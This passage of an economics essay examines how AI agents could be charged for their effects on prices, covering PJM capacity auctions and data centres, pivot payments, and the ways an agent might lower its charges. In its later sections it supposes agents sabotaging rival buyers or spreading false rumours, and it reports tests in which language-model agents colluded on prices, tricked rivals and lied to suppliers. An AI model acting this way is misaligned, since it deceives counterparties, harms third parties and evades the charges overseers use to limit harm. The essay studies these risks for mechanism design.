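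These are good arguments against a tax, but they don't show that the price rise has no effect on the people who pay it. The other buyers are 900 dollars worse off, and they receive none of the 1,100 dollars unless they own shares in the manufacturers. They didn't agree to this and received no compensation, so Korinek and Balwit's definition of an externality seems to cover their loss.

An impact penalty that added up the size of each person's gain or loss would count 2,000 dollars of change here, while subtracting the losses from the gains leaves a net gain of 200 dollars. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) would leave out most of that change, because it would count the higher price only to the extent that it affected what the agent itself could still afford.

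Even a small agent causes transfers. The catalyst agent's bill for computing was within 12 dollars of the cost to others, but its purchase raised the price by 1.2 cents an hour on a million hours, so other users paid sellers about 12,000 dollars more. As an agent's purchase gets smaller, the transfer shrinks in proportion to it, while the error in the charge shrinks with its square. For a small agent, the transfer as a fraction of the bill is about 1 divided by the sum of the two elasticities, so this fraction is largest where neither buyers nor sellers can easily adjust to a change in price.

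### When a transfer also causes waste

The case for ignoring pecuniary externalities assumes that people can trade everything that matters to them, including risk. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that a competitive economy almost never reaches the best available outcome when some markets are missing, such as insurance against certain risks, or when people lack information about what they are trading. A government that knew no more than the traders, and could not create the missing markets, could still in principle find taxes and subsidies that made some people better off and nobody worse off.

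Suppose there is an even chance that the agent will need its 200 litres next month, which would be worth 2,450 dollars to it. At the new price it would make a profit of 50 dollars, or 25 on average. The manufacturers have plenty of money, so they value an even chance of gaining 1,100 dollars at 550. The other buyers are small workshops with no savings, which would have to lay people off if the price rose. Their average loss is 450 dollars, but they would pay up to 675 in advance to avoid the risk.

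The agent's purchase passes the ordinary test, since 2,450 dollars is more than the 2,200 it costs others. Yet everyone could be better off without it, because the workshops could pay the manufacturers 560 dollars and the agent's owner 30 to keep the agent out of the market and still come out 85 dollars ahead.

Insurance would change this. For a premium of 500 dollars, the manufacturers could promise to pay the workshops 900 dollars if the price rose. The manufacturers would make 50 dollars on average, and the workshops would pay 175 dollars less than removing the risk was worth to them. Then the agent could buy its solvent without the waste, and the price rise would again be a transfer. Without insurance, a 2-dollar price rise takes money from people when they most need it, and the manufacturers' gain doesn't make up for that.

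Borrowing can also turn a price change into a real loss. Suppose an agent sells so many used machines that their price falls from 200 dollars to 160. A workshop that can borrow half the value of its machine can now borrow 80 dollars instead of 100, so it abandons a 20 dollar repair that would have returned 30. Buyers of used machines gain what sellers lose from the lower price, but nobody gains the 10 dollars of profit that the workshop loses. Eduardo Dávila and Anton Korinek later called such losses "collateral externalities" and those from missing insurance "distributive externalities".

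Greenwald and Stiglitz's result doesn't mean every price rise does harm. If the manufacturers were close to bankruptcy and the workshops were rich, the agent's purchase would bring money to the people who needed it more. To charge for these effects, a designer would have to know who was short of money or credit when the price moved, which a price list doesn't show.

### Data centres and the price of electricity capacity

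Companies that run or plan data centres, and the utilities that serve them, have recently moved a price that millions of people pay on the electricity grid PJM operates for 13 states in the eastern United States and the District of Columbia. Because these buyers are not AI agents, the case is evidence of how large purchases affect a price, but not much evidence of how an AI agent would behave.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays the owners of power plants to keep them available, normally three years ahead. It uses a forecast of demand to decide how much to buy, and it pays every successful seller in an area the same price. The price per megawatt-day was $28.92 for the year from June 2024. According to *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, it rose to $269.92, $329.17 and $333.44 in the next three auctions, and was $325 in the July 2026 auction.

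Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, compared the cost of these auctions with what they would have cost without data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion (38 percent) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion (46 percent). Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, cautioned that the July figure was preliminary and came without an explanation of the method, but the monitor published the same four-auction total in its report on the first half of the year.

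The $29.4 billion is an increase in the revenue of the whole capacity market. It includes money that buyers pay on behalf of the data centres themselves, so it doesn't measure the cost to others as an economist would define it. In the solvent market with fixed supply, the matching figure is the $2,000 rise in the manufacturers' revenue. The cost to others in that market is $2,400, and the other buyers lose $1,600.

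Supply in PJM was close to fixed. The July auction bought 138,318 megawatts, of which Power Magazine counted only about 525 as new or upgraded. Each extra dollar on the daily price per megawatt sends about $50 million a year to the owners of capacity, nearly all of it for capacity they already had. High prices may keep old plants from closing, but most of the increase looks more like the transfer of $800 from solvent buyers to manufacturers than like the cost of adding capacity.

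Customers still pay the increase when a large buyer raises prices. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimated that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power from January to July 2026, or 9 percent of the total. If a supplier passed all of that on, a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $9 more a month. The estimate covers only the capacity market, and Utility Dive (2026) noted that it leaves out any effect on the price of electricity itself or of transmission.

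Some customers are protected from the price rise in a way the workshops were not. PJM points out that $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because utilities that own power plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price for that supply. Customers whose suppliers have neither pay the full increase.

### How much of the rise the data centres caused

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put the main blame on PJM. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells a model of the American grid, and spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes a shortage of capacity to the surge in data centres and problems in global supply chains. Charles River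 Associates' *Grid under pressure* adds the closure of old plants as a cause.

The monitor acknowledges that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. These explanations may also be more compatible than they look, because shares of the blame need not add up to 100 percent. In the solvent market with a limit of 550 litres, suppose two agents take 100 litres each and the price rises from 10 to 13 dollars. If only one of them had bought, the price would have been 11 dollars. The monitor's kind of comparison therefore makes each agent responsible for 2 dollars of the increase, and their shares add up to 4 dollars even though the price rose by only 3. In the same way, removing the data centres and correcting PJM's model could each have cut the price by a large amount.

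Much of the demand also came from data centres that may never be built. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the monitor found that speculative forecasts had raised prices in the December 2025 auction by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centres had raised them by 4 percent. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, objected that utilities were forecasting 32 gigawatts of new data centres in the PJM region by 2028. At about $30 billion a gigawatt, building them would cost nearly a trillion dollars.

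A price charge applies only to what an agent uses, so an agent that planned a large purchase and then dropped it would pay nothing, even if other people had paid more in the meantime because sellers or planners expected it to buy. Charging agents for reserving resources as well as using them would cover part of that cost.

Some prices in this market also reflect administrative rules rather than trade. The largest cause of the rise in PJM's electricity prices in the first half of 2026 was a penalty, by default $2,000 per megawatt-hour, that enters the price when operators let a transmission line exceed its limit. Monitoring Analytics attributed 45 percent of the increase to this penalty and objected to how PJM triggers it, mostly by lowering the limits that its software applies. A designer who charged an agent the published price would therefore pass on an amount that administrators had chosen.

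### What regulators did

In early 2025 PJM and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, agreed on a maximum and a minimum price for the next two auctions. According to Utility Dive, the monitor estimated that these limits reduced capacity costs by $13.1 billion. In April 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, accepted an extension of the limits. The July auction then cleared at the new maximum. PJM estimated in a simulation that without the limits, the price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $29.7 billion.

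The cap protected customers, but it also kept the price too low to clear the market. PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard, so customers now face a higher risk of power cuts, which doesn't appear on their bills. An agent that paid the capped price would be undercharged for whatever it added to that risk.

Regulators then considered who should pay. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies had pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises due to their data centres. Bowring argued that PJM's rules made this impossible. He wanted data centres to contract for their own power plants, or else to buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

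PJM proposed a single extra auction for about 6.8 gigawatts of new supply, with the cost spread over all customers in each zone. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant* reports that FERC accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months because this way of sharing the cost "may be unjust and unreasonable". A month later PJM filed a version that ties each share of the cost to the growth of large users. In October FERC also rejected a proposal to leave new large users out of the demand forecast for the regular auctions, but allowed PJM to refile it.

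State consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its next regular auction, due to open on 9 December 2026, until the forecast no longer included data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*). The monitor expected the auction to add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the cap would keep costs near their current level (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). On 27 November, advocates from five states asked FERC to intervene.

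A separate auction would remove the pecuniary externality but raise the total cost. Suppose a rule made the solvent agent buy only from new production, in the version where supply can grow. The other buyers would keep their 500 litres at 10 dollars a litre. The agent's 200 litres would cost manufacturers between 10 and 14 dollars each to make, or 2,400 dollars in total, compared with the 2,200 dollars that the agent cost others in the shared market. The total is 200 dollars higher because manufacturers would make solvent at up to 14 dollars a litre while some workshops used litres worth less than 12 dollars to them.

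The rule would waste that 200 dollars if the workshops had insurance, but it could be worth having if they didn't. The agent arrives half the time, so the extra production costs 100 dollars on average, while uninsured workshops would pay 225 dollars more than their average loss to avoid the risk.

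## Can an agent manipulate the prices it is charged?

An agent that takes the price of solvent as given buys 200 litres a month at 12 dollars a litre. But the price is 10 + *q*/100 dollars a litre when the agent buys *q* litres a month, so each extra litre adds a cent to the price of all the others. An agent that accounts for this will buy less.

The first litre is still worth 16 dollars to the agent and each further litre 2 cents less, so *q* litres are worth 16*q* − *q*²/100. After paying the market price, the agent keeps

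16*q* − *q*²/100 − *q*(10 + *q*/100) = 6*q* − *q*²/50

which is greatest at 150 litres. The table compares this with the purchase of 200 litres and with what happens under a pivot payment. The agent's surplus is what the solvent is worth to it minus what it pays, and total surplus is what the solvent is worth to the agent minus what others lose.

| | Litres | Agent pays | Cost to others | Agent's surplus | Total surplus |
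|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the price as given | 200 | $2,400 | $2,200 | $400 | $600 |
| Agent foresees its effect on the price | 150 | $1,725 | $1,612.50 | $450 | $562.50 |
| Agent makes a pivot payment | 200 | $2,200 | $2,200 | $600 | $600 |

With the pivot payment, the agent again buys 200 litres, because buying more no longer raises the price of the earlier litres. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom) describes this payment as charging for each unit the price that would have cleared the market if the buyer had stopped at that unit. The agent then pays 10*q* + *q*²/200, and its net gain is 6*q* − 3*q*²/200, which is greatest at 200 litres.

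Buying less does not in itself harm others. At 150 litres, the agent pays 112.50 dollars more than the others lose, so as a group they are still better off than if it had never entered the market. They would have gained 200 dollars from the larger purchase, but the agent had no obligation to buy more. However, an agent with a reason to lower the price may also find harmful ways to do it.

### Making other buyers bid less

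The price of solvent depends partly on what the workshops that also use it will pay. Suppose the agent damages their machines, so that each litre is worth 6 dollars less to them, or spreads a false rumour that makes banks cut off their credit, so that they bid 6 dollars less for each litre even though it is as useful to them as before. In both cases their demand falls from 1,000 − 50*p* litres to 700 − 50*p*, and the agent can buy its 200 litres at 9 dollars each instead of 12.

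| | No interference | Machines damaged | Credit cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the agent buys | $10 | $7 | $7 |
| Price after it takes 200 litres | $12 | $9 | $9 |
| Agent's bill | $2,400 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Others' loss from the interference | $0 | $2,550 | $450 |
| Others' loss from the 200 litres | $2,200 | $1,600 | $2,200 |
| Others' total loss | $2,200 | $4,150 | $2,650 |

The agent's bill falls by 600 dollars while the harm the agent does rises. If the agent damaged the machines, 1,800 dollars covers the loss of the solvent, because the workshops now have less use for it, but the bill leaves out the damage. If the agent cut off the workshops' credit, the bill doesn't even cover the loss of the solvent. Each litre the workshops give up is worth 6 dollars more to them than they can offer, so the price after the purchase, which is normally an upper limit on the cost, is too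 low.

Prices are the same in the two cases because a bid depends both on how much someone wants a thing and on how much money she can raise. A designer who saw only the prices might conclude that the agent's impact had shrunk. The designer could not simply penalise the agent whenever other people's bids fell, because the workshops would also bid less for solvent if the agent's owner won their customers by making a better product, and most people would regard that as fair competition.

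### Owning the suppliers and avoiding the market

An agent could also buy the manufacturers, so that whatever it paid for solvent came back to it as profit. In the example, it would earn the most by using 280 litres itself and selling the workshops 240 litres at 15.20 dollars a litre. With ordinary trade, the workshops would buy 400 litres at 12 dollars. Compared with that, the agent and the manufacturers would together gain 640 dollars a month, and the workshops would lose 1,024. The last litre the agent used would be worth 10.40 dollars to it and 15.20 to a workshop.

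If the designers deducted the charge from the agent's reward, the agent would not get the money back. But it would now set the price of solvent and could charge itself a low one. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) would at least penalise the takeover if owning the manufacturers made the agent's other goals easier to achieve.

An agent can also cut its bill by using things that have no price. Suppose it replaces 150 of its 200 litres with a process that draws on a stream nobody charges for, and buys the other 50 at 10.50 dollars a litre. Its bill for materials falls from 2,400 dollars to 525, even if the process harms the people who depend on the stream. The better an agent is at finding cheap plans, the more likely it is to find unpriced resources like this one.

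### An agent with most of the money

Suppose an agent has 99,000 dollars a day to spend, and everyone else in the region has 1,000 dollars a day between them. The agent wants to build a data centre on rented land where the wheat that feeds these people is grown. To keep their food, they would offer the landowner all 1,000 dollars. The agent can outbid them with 1,001 dollars, about 1 percent of its budget.

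A charge based on willingness to pay couldn't exceed 1,000 dollars a day here, because people can't pay more than they have. A pivot payment has the same limit if it uses their bids. Weighting losses by income would raise the charge, but its size would then depend almost entirely on the weights.

When the agent wants the same things as other people, the price mostly reflects its own demand. If it spends $9,500 a day on a fixed supply of electricity and everyone else spends $500 combined, halving its spending cuts the price by nearly half, although nobody else's needs have changed. An imbalance this large would probably last only if the agent also owned much of what it bought. Otherwise its purchases would keep moving money to other people, who could then bid more.

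### How pivot payments fail

A pivot payment removes the agent's reason to buy too little, but it doesn't help if the agent has already weakened other buyers. Based on what the workshops bid after the interference, the payment for 200 litres would be 1,600 dollars, even less than the market price. To charge the full 4,150 or 2,650 dollars, someone would have to estimate what the workshops would have bid without the interference.

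Agents can also escape pivot payments by acting together. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two radio licences. One company wants both licences or nothing and would pay 2 billion dollars for the pair. Two others want one licence each and value it at half a billion dollars. The first company should get both licences. But if the other two each bid 2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing.

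The two bidders pay nothing because the rule measures the effect of removing one bidder at a time. If either dropped out, the highest possible total of the remaining bids would still be 2 billion dollars, so neither appears to cost the others anything, although together they cost the first company 2 billion. A single bidder could do the same by registering under two names.

An AI agent may find it easy to pose as several bidders, since it can run many copies of itself and might be able to open an account for each. Whether this saves money depends on what the other bidders want. In the solvent market, 200 copies buying a litre each would pay 200 dollars more than one agent buying for all of them. In the licence auction, splitting into two saves 2 billion, but that saving would disappear if the first company valued the licences separately at 1 billion each.

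Ausubel and Milgrom show that this weakness never arises when every bidder regards the items as substitutes, the condition that also guaranteed clearing prices for indivisible goods. If even one bidder doesn't, the weakness can arise for some valuations of the other bidders. A laboratory and a furnace that are useful only together could create the same weakness as the pair of licences. A designer who used pivot payments would therefore have to know which accounts belonged to the same agent and which agents were cooperating.

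### Prices frozen in advance

A designer could instead charge the agent at prices recorded before it acted. If the recorded price of solvent is 10 dollars a litre, 200 litres cost the agent 2,000 dollars whether or not the workshops can still pay, so ruining their credit no longer reduces the charge. This removes one motive for hurting the workshops, but the agent still pays nothing for the damage, and it may have other motives, such as taking over their customers.

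Frozen prices work badly for a large agent even if it is honest. If the price is frozen at 10 dollars, the agent buys 300 litres and the total surplus is 450 dollars, less than the 562.50 dollars when it bought strategically. Freezing the price at 12 dollars would lead it to buy the right amount, but the designer would have to predict that purchase to choose the price.

Old prices also don't reflect later changes. If a drought begins after prices are recorded, the charge for water stays low even though taking it now does more harm. A material invented after that point has no recorded price. And an agent that knows when the designer will record prices can manipulate them beforehand.

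Charging the agent the higher of the frozen and current prices would deal with the drought. After the credit cut, it would also raise the agent's bill from 1,800 to 2,000 dollars, though that is still 200 less than the workshops and manufacturers together lose from the purchase. But it would overcharge the agent if prices had fallen for a good reason, such as a new factory. Sellers don't have to honour old prices, so the designer would have to deduct any difference from the agent's reward.

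### Collusion between language models

This matters little if agents accept the prices they find. In an early test, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own sales and profits, and both firms' prices, from the previous 100 rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

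The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by being the only one to change its price. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit produced profits close to a monopoly's. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

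The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices, by about 5 percent of the markup a monopolist would charge. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

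If sellers collude, an agent that buys from them pays more than its purchases cost other people. If buyers collude, they pay less than that cost, which is the greater worry for a designer who relies on prices to limit harm. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Bidders that bid low in such an auction can make a resource look less valuable to the loser than it is. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the markets between them.

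How a designer connects the model to the market can matter as much as the prompt. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. High prices are hard to sustain in this market. Prices ended near cost after 10 million rounds in 20 of the 21 pairings of standard learning algorithms that did not include one called UCB.

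Language-model agents that saw the full price history and set a price every round kept prices well above cost when they played one another. Agents that saw only summaries, and every 25 rounds chose a set of prices and the probability of charging each, moved towards the competitive price. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents of different designs, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, which could keep both prices above cost. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of a high price.

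### Bargaining and deception

Agents that can talk to other traders have more ways to influence a price. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents for customers and businesses search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use it to measure the economic gains and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, which six models ran for more than 500 users, with total sales of over 14,000 dollars. Businesses of this size are too small to affect market prices. Some agents have also run them badly. Futurism describes one that ran a machine in a newspaper's offices, started with 1,000 dollars and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

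In simulations, newer models do much better and sometimes try to control the market. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to accept a minimum price of $2.15 a drink and then charged $2.14. Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. It also tried to become its rivals' wholesaler, offering them discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. As their wholesaler, it could influence both what its rivals paid for stock and what they charged customers.

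Individual suppliers are easier to influence than a whole market. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a vending machine alone six times, with a simulated year to make money in each run. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying 1.35 dollars for a soda and had asked for a price of 1.00 but been refused. It told another supplier that it was paying 1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

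A price charge based on the new invoice would be 26 percent lower for each soda, even though sodas were still worth as much to everyone else. A published market price would be harder to distort with a lie to one supplier. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that they had forgotten to charge for. A charge based on invoices would leave out those goods.

Models differ considerably in their willingness to collude. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Manipulation isn't necessary for success in this test. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied.
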